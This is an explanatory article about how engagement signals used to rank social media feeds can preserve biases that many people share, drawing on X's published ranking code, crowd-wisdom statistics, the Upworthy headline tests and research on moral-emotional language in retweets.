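# Which Human Biases Aggregated Engagement Signals Encode

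## What engagement signals record and how feeds use them

An engagement signal is any recorded user action that a system treats as evidence of what to show or produce next, such as clicking on, liking, sharing, replying to, rating or lingering over a piece of content. Aggregated engagement signals combine these records across large numbers of people. Social media companies use them to decide which posts to show to whom. AI developers use a closely related signal, people's ratings of chatbot answers, to train language models.

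Psychologists and computer scientists have reported that many people seem to react more to moral outrage, attacks on a rival group, bad news and surprises than to calmer material of similar worth. If most people share a tendency, adding up their actions may preserve it while individual quirks cancel out. A system built on the totals would then consistently favor the same kinds of content. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is in practice and whether "bias" is the right word for it.

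Besides clicks, platform companies want advertising revenue and users who are content enough to come back. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, these aims don't help a program choose the next post for a particular person, because nobody can measure how one choice affects revenue or happiness months later. A platform uses engagement as a substitute because it can observe whether the user acted on each post it showed.

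### What each action can show

A click shows that a headline or thumbnail got someone to open an item. People click before they read or watch, so a click doesn't measure whether they were glad they opened it. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020), a study of a news app, notes that users do not always like what they clicked. Before 2012, YouTube optimized for click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then started using watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform employees and academics, relays YouTube's account that this change reduced clicks in the short term but led more users to stay in the long term.

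A like usually expresses approval, but it doesn't show what the person approves of. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress. A missing like is even harder to interpret. LinkedIn's engineers observed that people using its search hesitate to like or comment on old posts and on posts by strangers, so they used time spent on a post as a signal. *Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024) describes giving a post a 1 if the searcher spends more than a set number of seconds on it, and a 0 otherwise.

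A share records one person's response to a post and also shows the post to that person's audience. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) sorts actions by the mental effort behind them and classes sharing and liking as fast reactions. Sharing takes one click, people often do it without reading, and it can signal loyalty to a group. The paper classes replies as slow, since replying requires reading, writing a text and defending a position.

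Effort is weak evidence of approval, though, because people reply both to posts that delight them and to posts that enrage them. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and senior author of a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), argues in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms mistake both kinds of reply for a wish to see more of the same. The mix of actions does carry some information about the source a post links to. Among X posts with the same total engagement, Li and Gao found that replies made up an average of 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility websites, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. This difference doesn't show whether the people replying agreed with what they read.

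Unlike all of these signals, time spent requires no decision from the user. It still tracks interest to some degree. In a simulated browsing task, *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* (2022) found that people who paused longer on a post were more likely to like or share it. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) in the logarithm of viewing time was associated with odds about 1.4 times as high. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argued that optimizing for pauses would favor trashy content that people cannot help staring at. It therefore welcomed the apparent absence of pausing from the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023, though X has since added it.

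### From predictions to a ranked feed

Engagement-based ranking orders items by the predicted probability of such actions, each multiplied by a weight. The method is easiest to see on X, which has published large parts of its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the program first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). These include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow as well as those they do. Filters remove posts that are too old or that the user has already seen.

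A machine-learning model then estimates, for this user and each remaining post, how probable each action is. Engineers train such a model on past showings. Each training example pairs a user and a post with a record of what the user did next, and training adjusts the model so that its probabilities come closer to what people actually do. If users with a certain history liked 3 in every 100 posts of a certain kind, the model should output about 3% for the next such pairing. The description of its feed that X (2026) published in May lists 15 of these probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a pause and a block. The program combines them into one number:

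score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user takes action i on the post, and wᵢ is the weight the platform gives that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower the score of a post that seems likely to provoke them. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly, the program sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

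An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that a user will like post A and a 0.2% chance that they will reply to it. For post B, it predicts a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.052 |
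| Post B | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 | 0.040 |

B ranks first with the heavier weight on replies, while A ranks first with equal weights. The order flips when a reply counts for 2.5 likes, even if the user and the posts stay the same. Li and Gao therefore separate the formula's predictions from its weights. The platform can check its predictions against what users do, but setting the weights requires a judgment about how much each reaction is worth. X, for example, has weighted a reply many times as heavily as a like.

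Adding the terms also makes the actions interchangeable, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. If a reply has ten times the weight of a like, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to a post's score as ten percentage points of like probability. A post that almost nobody will reply to can therefore reach the top of the feed if enough people will like it.

Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms beyond the formula, and that most platforms give substantial weight to separate measures of quality, such as scores that mark down clickbait. Outsiders know much more about the structure of these systems than about the numbers in them. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, label list or setting that X did not release. The live system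 may also override numbers that do appear in the code. For example, one default multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the live system uses that value.

### What it means to encode a bias

A signal encodes a bias when a model trained to predict that signal scores content higher because it has a feature people are biased toward. This can happen without any engineer intending it or writing a rule for it.

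Suppose two posts report the same news with the same accuracy, but one adds an insult aimed at the rival party. Readers share the plain version 1.0% of the time and the insulting version 1.2% of the time. A model that forecasts shares well will predict the higher rate for the insulting post. If the feed's score gives shares a weight of w, the insult adds 0.002 × w. Better prediction doesn't remove this advantage, because readers do share the insulting post more often.

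The insult may also make some readers more likely to block the author, which lowers the post's score because blocks have a negative weight. The insult's net effect on the score is the sum of the changes in each reaction's probability, each multiplied by that reaction's weight, and it can be zero or negative. A bias that researchers find in shares alone may therefore shrink or disappear in the final ranking. It may also grow if replies show the same bias and have a larger weight.

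X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on a model to learn relevance from users' engagement histories. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, concludes that any slant in the newer system lies within a model that learned from likes, replies and retweets, whereas earlier code openly singled out Elon Musk's posts. It also says this model favors right-wing extremist content because populist accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but confirming it requires measuring what people respond to and what the feed then shows them, not just reading the code.

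### How researchers measure the effect

Click-through rate is the simplest of these measures. If a site shows a headline 1,000 times and 30 people click, the rate is 3%. Dividing by the number of showings corrects for some items reaching more people than others. Researchers who count shares or likes often can't make that correction, because platforms seldom disclose how many people saw a post.

Many studies of such counts report an incidence rate ratio, the factor by which the expected count is multiplied for each added unit of some feature. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by the psychologists William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, in which each additional moral-emotional word (one that carries both a moral judgement and an emotion, such as "shame") made a message 12% more likely to be shared. Read as an incidence rate ratio, that is 1.12. A post that would otherwise get 100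 shares would get, on average, 112 with one such word and about 125 with two, because the factors multiply. The increase is proportional, so a post that would otherwise get two shares gains only about a quarter of a share from the first word.

Both measures describe how people respond, whereas amplification describes what the platform does with those responses. Amplification is how much more often a ranking system shows a kind of content than a baseline feed does. If angry posts make up 20% of the baseline feed and 30% of the ranked feed, the system amplifies them by a factor of 1.5.

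The usual baseline for measuring amplification is the chronological feed, which in common usage shows posts and reposts from followed accounts, newest first. Twitter's feed worked this way before it introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016. The chronological feed is a convenient comparison, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling the user. However, it already reflects people's biases in what they choose to repost, so it is not a neutral baseline, and amplification measures only what ranking adds to those biases.

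The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement. The ranked feed is the whole production system, including its quality scores, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the "chronological" group often gets some quality filters too. When researchers moved Facebook users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Facebook's usual ranking combined engagement with terms meant to demote unreliable sources, and the experiment could not separate the two, so the rise does not show that ranking by engagement favors reliable sources.

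Correlational evidence is also harder to interpret than randomized evidence. A correlational study might collect a million posts and find that the hostile ones get more shares. But hostile posts may also cover more gripping topics or come from more popular authors, and statistical controls remove such differences only in part. Li and Gao stress that the ranking system is another confounder, since a post may have many shares because the platform showed it widely. Selection also distorts the data. If a platform ranks by engagement plus quality, a poor post reaches the feed only when its predicted engagement is unusually high. Poor quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

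Randomization addresses these problems by letting chance decide who sees what. Researchers can randomize the content, for example by showing some readers a story under a negative headline and others the same story under a neutral one, which isolates people's response to the feature that varies. They can also randomize the ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the platforms' default ranking or one of five alternatives. This design measures how a change in ranking affects the people who see it, but effects measured against the default ranking are not interchangeable with effects measured against a chronological feed.

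Experiments on individual viewers almost inevitably miss how the people who write posts adapt. If writers learn that hostile posts reach more people, they may write more of them, which would then also appear in the chronological feed. The measured gap between the ranked and chronological feeds could narrow even as the total effect of ranking grew.

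## Why averaging removes individual noise but keeps shared bias

The case for expecting engagement signals to encode common human biases rests on four premises:

1. Individual variation is roughly independent. One person scrolls past a post because the bus has arrived, another likes it because it mentions their home town, and these accidents have nothing to do with each other.
2. People lean the same way on some feature. An insult or a negative word, say, makes most people slightly more likely to respond, whatever the content is worth.
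3. The system can detect the feature and act on it.
4. The lean persists, and nothing pushes back equally hard. People don't tire of the feature, and no negative weight or quality score cancels what it gains.

If all four conditions hold, adding users makes the system's estimate of the lean more exact but doesn't make the lean smaller. The system then keeps ranking content with the feature above equally good content without it. This establishes the direction of the effect but not its strength, which may be small and depends on the size of the lean and the weights in the ranking formula.

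Each premise can fail separately. If the random variations in people's behavior are correlated, the totals stay noisy, and the system may promote posts for reasons that have little to do with either quality or bias. If people are biased in different directions, there is no shared bias to find. If the system can't detect the feature people respond to, their bias remains in the data but doesn't affect the ranking. And if an insult lowers a post's score through blocks as much as it raises it through shares, the post's ranking doesn't change, even though readers are biased.

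### Separating noise from bias

A simple model makes the argument precise. Write the response of user i to item j as

yᵢⱼ = qⱼ + b·xⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here qⱼ is the item's worth, xⱼ is how much of the feature it contains, b is the shared bias, and eᵢⱼ is individual noise, which averages zero across people. The mean response of n users is

ȳⱼ = qⱼ + b·xⱼ + ēⱼ

If the noise is independent across users and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the mean has standard deviation σ/√n, which halves each time the number of users quadruples. The term b·xⱼ doesn't depend on n, so adding users doesn't shrink it.

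Suppose people rate posts on a five-point scale, individual noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and an insult adds 0.2 points to the average rating. With 25 raters, the noise in the mean is also 0.2 points, so the insult's effect is hard to see. With 10,000 raters, the noise falls to 0.01 points but the insult still adds 0.2, so the average is a very precise measurement of the post's worth plus 0.2 points.

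This distinction appears in research on the "wisdom of crowds", where the average of many guesses often beats most of the individual guesses. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) attribute this effect to averaging, which helps to cancel "idiosyncratic biases and random errors". Idiosyncratic biases cancel because one person's habit of guessing high offsets another's habit of guessing low, but a habit that everyone shares remains in the average.

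*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured noise and bias separately, using probability forecasts of political events from a four-year tournament. For untrained forecasters, simple averaging lowered the mean squared error by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 because the averages were more biased and lost some information. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 brought a small further gain, mostly by reducing noise, but the averages were still too close to 50%.

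A shared bias can also survive experience. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, the handicaps that favorites must overcome. The crowd picked favorites too often, even when the bettors knew that the spreads were stacked against favorites, and the bias grew as the season went on. But when the crowd estimated the difference in points instead, its predictions were unbiased. The bias therefore depended on the task as well as the people, which is a reason to expect a click and a considered rating of the same post to carry different biases.

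A crowd of biased members can be inaccurate and still be more accurate than the individuals in it. Where a true value exists, one person's expected squared error is the squared bias plus σ², while the crowd's is the squared bias plus σ²/n, which is smaller however large the bias is. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), which reanalyzes the football experiment, makes the same point. So even if a platform's totals predict better than any one user's behavior, the platform can't conclude that those totals are unbiased.

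We can check football predictions against the final score, but we have no comparable outcome for checking clicks. Responses alone let us estimate only the sum qⱼ + b·xⱼ. To separate worth (qⱼ) from bias (b·xⱼ), we need other evidence about what people value.

### How many people it takes to see a small tilt

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used headline tests from the news site Upworthy and estimated that each negative word in a headline of average length raised its click-through rate by 2.3%. The data held about 5.7 million clicks on 370 million showings, a click rate of 1.54%. A 2.3% rise on that base is 0.035 percentage points, or about 35 extra clicks per 100,000 showings.

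To tell such a difference from luck, an analyst compares it with the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two equally good headlines. For two headlines with n impressions each and a click rate of p, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Requiring the lift d to equal two standard errors gives

n = 8p(1 − p)/d² = 8 × 0.0154 × 0.9846 / 0.000354² ≈ 970,000

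Each version therefore needs roughly a million impressions, and even then the measured gap would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. A single reader's clicks could not reveal the tilt, because someone who saw 100 headlines a day would need more than 50 years to supply the data.

Upworthy's individual tests were also far too small to detect the increase in clicks from one negative word. After filtering, Robertson and colleagues had 53,699 headlines with about 3,800 impressions each and an average click rate of 1.39%. At that size, the standard error of a comparison is 0.27 percentage points, more than eight times the increase itself. They could detect it only because they pooled 12,448 tests.

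Pooling tests was also necessary because two headlines usually differ in more than one word, so even a million impressions per version can show that one headline beats another but not why. In the model, each wording has its own qⱼ, and these differences average out only when more headlines are added, not more readers. When Robertson and colleagues allowed the effect of wording to vary between tests, the 99% confidence interval became almost three times as wide but still excluded zero.

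A ranking model routinely does this pooling. If 100 million people each see 100 posts in a day, the platform has 10 billion new showings to learn from. At that scale, a model can plausibly detect even very small shared biases in how people respond to a feature of a post, as long as its inputs contain information about that feature.

The Upworthy figures are weaker evidence that people lean the same way, because the archive records only totals for each headline and nothing about individuals. An average lift of 2.3% would appear either if every reader leaned slightly toward negative words or if one reader in ten leaned by 23% and the rest not at all. Most people share the bias only in the first case.

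### What happens when people's errors are correlated

The σ/√n rule assumes that one person's noise carries no information about another's. Suppose instead that the noise of every pair of users has a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always move together. The variance of the mean (the square of its standard deviation) is then

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n = σ²(1 − r)/n + rσ²

The first term on the right shrinks as users join, but the second doesn't, so the variance never falls below r times that of one person. Broomell and Budescu (2009) recount in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that Clemen and Winkler analyzed this problem for panels of experts in 1985 and expressed the answer as an equivalent number of independent experts. In the formula above, that number is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which can't exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a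 thousand is about as precise as ten independent members.

A correlation of just 0.01 between any two people would be hard to notice, but it prevents the average of a crowd of any size from being more precise than the average of 100 independent people. The table applies this to the five-point ratings, where the insult adds 0.2 points.

| Raters | Noise in the mean if independent | Noise in the mean if r = 0.01 | Equivalent independent raters if r = 0.01 |
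|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 |

Such a cap would make any single comparison too imprecise to detect a lift as small as Upworthy's. A click rate measured with the precision of 100 independent readers has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, or 35 times the lift.

Not every kind of correlation limits how much noise averaging can remove. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a large crowd can still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between its members (how much they vary together) becomes small as the crowd grows. Correlation within small circles of friends meets this condition. If each user's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with that of ten friends and none with anyone else's, the variance of the mean is 6σ²/n.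 This is six times the variance for independent noise, but it still falls toward zero as n grows.

The same value of r can also describe very different crowds. In an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), either all members copy the same signal, with a fixed probability, or they all decide independently. If that probability is 0.01, the pairwise correlation is also 0.01. This crowd is extremely precise 99 times in 100 and useless once, while a crowd with the same r under constant slight influence is a little off every time.

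Correlated error matters for bias mainly when it lines up with the feature. Luck that lifts one post for everyone who sees it won't average out over that post's viewers, but it will average out over thousands of posts if it falls equally often on insulting and polite ones. In that case, b takes longer to detect but doesn't change. If the luck falls more often on insulting posts, it becomes part of the b that the system learns.

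In one example, Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of Upworthy's tests, reported that 22% of them may not have randomized readers properly. The likely cause was a web cache that served everyone the same version of a page until that copy expired, then served the next version. People who saw the same headline would then also have seen it at a similar time of day, with the same stories in the news. The teams that had used the archive reran their analyses without those tests, and the estimate for negative words barely changed, so this source of correlation apparently had little to do with negativity.

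### Early votes and visible popularity

On most platforms, people see how others responded before they respond themselves, so some correlation is unavoidable. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this effect on a news-aggregation site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, and tracked how later readers responded. Positive manipulation made a further positive rating 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. After negative manipulation, readers tended to correct the score.

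Because of this asymmetry, early luck pushes scores upward overall as well as adding noise. A comment that happens to get a positive first vote keeps much of the advantage, while one that gets a negative first vote tends to recover. If comments with some feature attract quick approval, this herding would give them a larger lead than independent readers would have.

A vote can also affect people who never look at the score. In *Good Question!*, a study of 22,856 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. Because votes affect the site's ranking, an upvoted question became more visible and more likely to receive an answer.

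*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) demonstrates most clearly how visible popularity affects totals. In this music experiment, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the band and song names. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

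Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. They were also less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* reported that inverting the displayed popularity made the false ranking self-fulfilling for most songs, though not for the market as a whole.

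Recruiting more listeners within one world would not have removed this error, because later listeners built on what earlier ones had done. But the error differed in direction from world to world, so it was shared noise rather than shared bias. The two are easy to confuse on a real platform, which has only one history. The success of a single post is therefore poor evidence of a common human bias, while a feature that raises success across many unrelated posts is much better evidence.

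Comments can also correlate people's responses, since everyone who opens a post may see the same few. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomized the comments under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached about a million users. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15–43% compared with no comments, but supportive comments had little effect. If other topics show the same pattern, posts that draw opposition would gain engagement from people who might otherwise have scrolled past, and a system trained on the totals would attribute that gain to the posts rather than to the comments.

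### Position in the feed

People also respond more to whatever is near the top of a feed. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to pick posts they wanted to read more about. Each participant saw ten posts at a time, and the researchers rotated the order so that the same post appeared at different ranks. The odds that a post was picked were about 40% lower at ranks 6 to 10 than at the top. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, and rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be.

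In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) had participants choose one of ten articles about the same event. They randomized the order of the articles and, in one of two experiments, the like and share counts beside them. Using a model fitted to these choices, they estimated that moving an article from the bottom of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 141–162%, and that replacing the lowest counts with the highest raised it by 158–268%.

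Chan and colleagues, however, found no effect of visible counts. Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. The Reddit posts displayed their real counts, and all of them had already appeared in a feed of popular posts, so the counts gave readers little reason to prefer one post over another. D'Ignazi and colleagues randomly assigned counts from a deliberately wide range, from a few likes to around a thousand, to articles that covered the same news. Displayed popularity seems to matter when the gaps are large and the items are otherwise similar.

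The position effect is more consistent. It also appears in *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a live feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, where likes and reposts depended strongly on a post's position. That evidence is observational, so differences between the posts may explain part of the pattern.

In the model, a post's position acts like a shared bias, though it isn't part of the content. It may affect nearly everyone in the same direction, few people notice it, and adding users makes its effect on the totals more exact. If a ranking system already places insulting posts higher, raw click counts will mix the appeal of the insult with the appeal of the top slot. Engineers can reduce this mixing by including position in their models or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, by shuffling some of the top posts so that clicks depend less on rank.

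### Why personalization doesn't remove a common tilt

Personalizing a feed doesn't remove a bias that its users share. Modern feeds predict what each user will do instead of averaging people, so a person who dislikes insults should get fewer of them. Each user's lean can be written as bᵢ = b + dᵢ, where b is the average lean and dᵢ is how far the user departs from it. A perfect personal model would learn bᵢ, which would correct the mistake of treating everyone as average. But every user's bᵢ includes b, so the average lean would appear in every personal model.

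Real systems can't learn bᵢ perfectly, because each person supplies too little data to measure a small lean. A standard remedy is to estimate each person's lean as a weighted mix of their own record and the average for everyone, with more weight on the personal record when it is more reliable. Suppose a reader has seen 10,000 headlines, half of them with a negative word, and people's leans typically differ from the average by 0.035 percentage points, the size of the Upworthy lift. The best mix would then put about 2% of the weight on the reader's own clicks and 98% on everyone else's. Training one large neural network on all users' records has a similar effect where personal data are scarce, though the network doesn't apply this formula explicitly.

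Strong personal tastes are much easier to learn. In the Reddit experiment, users had about 110% higher odds of selecting a post if they had listed its community as a favorite, and about 40% higher odds if they were interested in its topic. Rank also affected their selections. D'Ignazi and colleagues fitted a model in which political preferences differed between groups of users but the position effect was the same for everyone, an assumption they did not test. Personalization can therefore show football to one user and gardening to another, while a shared bias can still determine which football post comes first.

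The objection is stronger if people differ widely in the lean itself. Suppose individual leans follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is half the average lean, about 98% of people lean the same way, and even perfect personalization would push nearly everyone's feed in the same direction. If the standard deviation is five times the average, only about 58% do, and a system that knew each person's lean would promote insults to a slim majority and demote them for everyone else. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated measurements of the same people, which totals like those in the Upworthy archive don't provide.

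## Moral-emotional language

A bias towards moral-emotional words such as "hate" is among the most studied of the biases that most people may share. These words express both moral judgement and feeling, so the category excludes words like "duty" (judgement without much feeling) and "fear" (feeling without judgement). Psychologists use the term "moral contagion" for the idea that moral-emotional words help posts about moral and political issues spread.

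In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020) count an expression of emotion as moral if it reliably signals that the speaker thinks something matters to the good of society. Outrage usually meets this test, because people express it when they think someone has done wrong. Sadness usually doesn't, because people also feel it about events with no moral content, such as a pet dying of old age. Gratitude for a brave act can also meet the test, so the category includes more than attacks.

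### How researchers count it

The usual method starts from two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found 159 words in both and made these their moral-emotional category. Another 329 words appeared only in the moral dictionary and 819 only in the emotional one. A program then counts how many words from each category a post contains. To test the moral-emotional category, the researchers showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words and asked which set best combined morality and emotion, and 76% chose the moral-emotional set.

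Counting words takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it ignores context and misses anything that isn't on the lists. One tweet in the 2017 data called gay marriage "diabolical", a word that Brady and colleagues later said fits their definition but isn't on the lists.

The dictionaries' accuracy also depends on the subject. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) compared them with human judgements of whether a tweet expressed a moral view. Given one moral and one non-moral tweet about #MeToo, a model built on the dictionaries would rank the moral one higher about 83% of the time. For a collection of hate-speech messages, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance.

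Language models process the whole post instead. Researchers either describe the category in a prompt or train the model on posts that people have labelled. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice et al., 2025) tested both approaches at identifying whether a tweet had moral content. The best trained model agreed with human labels 76% of the time and a prompted GPT-4.1-nano 72%, modestly better than the dictionaries' 68–70%.

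### A 20% rise in retweets per word

For their 2017 study, Brady and colleagues counted these words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts in which most posts get nothing and a few get thousands:

ln(expected retweets) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂E + β₃ME + controls

M, E and ME are the numbers of purely moral, purely emotional and moral-emotional words in the tweet. The controls are the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet included a link, image or video. The incidence rate ratio (IRR) for each additional moral-emotional word is e^β₃.

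| Topic | Tweets | IRR, purely moral word | IRR, purely emotional word | IRR, moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

On average, each added moral-emotional word was associated with 20% more retweets (a ratio of 1.20). Moral-emotional words were the only category associated with more retweets on every topic, although purely emotional words had nearly as strong an association for same-sex marriage.

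Whether positive or negative moral-emotional language drew more retweets depended on the topic. On climate change, negative moral-emotional words predicted more retweets and positive ones made no clear difference. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, so users seem to have passed on whichever emotion suited the mood of the discussion. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent association across topics, and it predicted fewer retweets.

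The researchers also estimated each user's ideology from the accounts they followed, then separated retweets by the tweet's author's own side from retweets by the other side. People mostly follow like-minded accounts, so retweets would cluster within camps whatever the wording, but the researchers tested whether moral-emotional words widened the gap. The estimated boost from these words was greater within the author's camp than outside it, by 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change. The gun control result only just reached statistical significance, and the estimate for same-sex marriage was too imprecise to show whether the gap widened. Still, a conservative and a liberal could both favor moral-emotional wording and share entirely different posts.

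### A test with the letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn reran the 2017 analysis on the original data and got the same figures. When they removed the controls, the IRR for gun control rose from 1.19 to 1.36, and the IRR for same-sex marriage fell from 1.17 to 1.08, which chance could explain. They then applied the same dictionaries and type of model to six other sets of tweets, which they called a test of out-of-sample prediction. If people respond to moral emotion in general, the effect should also appear in tweets that weren't used to discover it.

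Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six sets of tweets, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. They predicted less sharing of #MeToo tweets and did not reliably predict sharing in the other three sets. When Burton and colleagues added the 2017 study's controls, the COVID-19 figure dropped from 1.15 to 1.01.

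For comparison, they ran a deliberately absurd version of the analysis that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet instead of moral-emotional words. In the table, "n.s." marks estimates that do not differ significantly from 1, which would mean no effect.

| Dataset | Tweets | IRR per moral-emotional word | IRR per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
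| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (n.s.) | 1.00 (n.s.) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (n.s.) | 0.89 |

The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six datasets. In five, a model using only the letter count fit better, on a standard measure, than one using only the moral-emotional word count. People presumably don't retweet a message because it contains the letter Y, so the letter count must reflect some other difference between tweets, such as their length, subject or author. The same could be true of the moral-emotional word count.

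Researchers also have to choose which controls to include and what to do about the few tweets that go viral. In the three largest datasets, Burton and colleagues ran the regression using many combinations of controls, both with all tweets and without the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared. Depending on the dataset and these choices, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing, less sharing or no difference. None of the choices was obviously wrong. A tweet with 100,000 retweets is a normal product of how sharing works, unlike a response ten times slower than average in a reaction-time experiment, which probably means that the participant wasn't paying attention.

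This critique weakens the claim that the words cause sharing more than the claim that the two go together. The Brexit and Women's March datasets are small, and their margins of error include a 10% rise in sharing per word. The election dataset contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how they differ from tweets that nobody shared. The #MeToo dataset is the serious exception, with 151,035 tweets and a margin of error entirely below 1.

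Even that exception may depend on the measure. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano identify moral content in all nine datasets, this content predicted more retweets in seven, including #MeToo, where the IRR was 1.92. But moral content is a broader category than moral-emotional language. Their comparison with dictionaries is also inconsistent, because the dictionary figures they list for the three 2017 topics match those for purely moral words, while most of the others match those for moral-emotional words.

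### The replication and the experiments

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) answered with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. The replication's five topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks during the pandemic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*. The incidence rate ratio (IRR) was 1.15. The effect also appeared when they used GPT-3.5 to measure moral-emotional language.

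The same paper pools 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4,821,006 messages. The published version reports an average IRR of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.20). The 12% figure that Cunningham and colleagues cited comes from an earlier version. William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, who were first and last author on the 2017 study, also ran this meta-analysis, so although the data came from several groups, people with a stake in the answer decided how to combine them. The interval is for the average across studies, not for the effect on a new topic, where the result could resemble the one for #MeToo.

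The replication makes it unlikely that the 2017 result was a fluke. It doesn't resolve the objection raised by the letter test, because a correlation due to a confounder can replicate in a larger study just as reliably as one due to a causal effect. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary the wording themselves.

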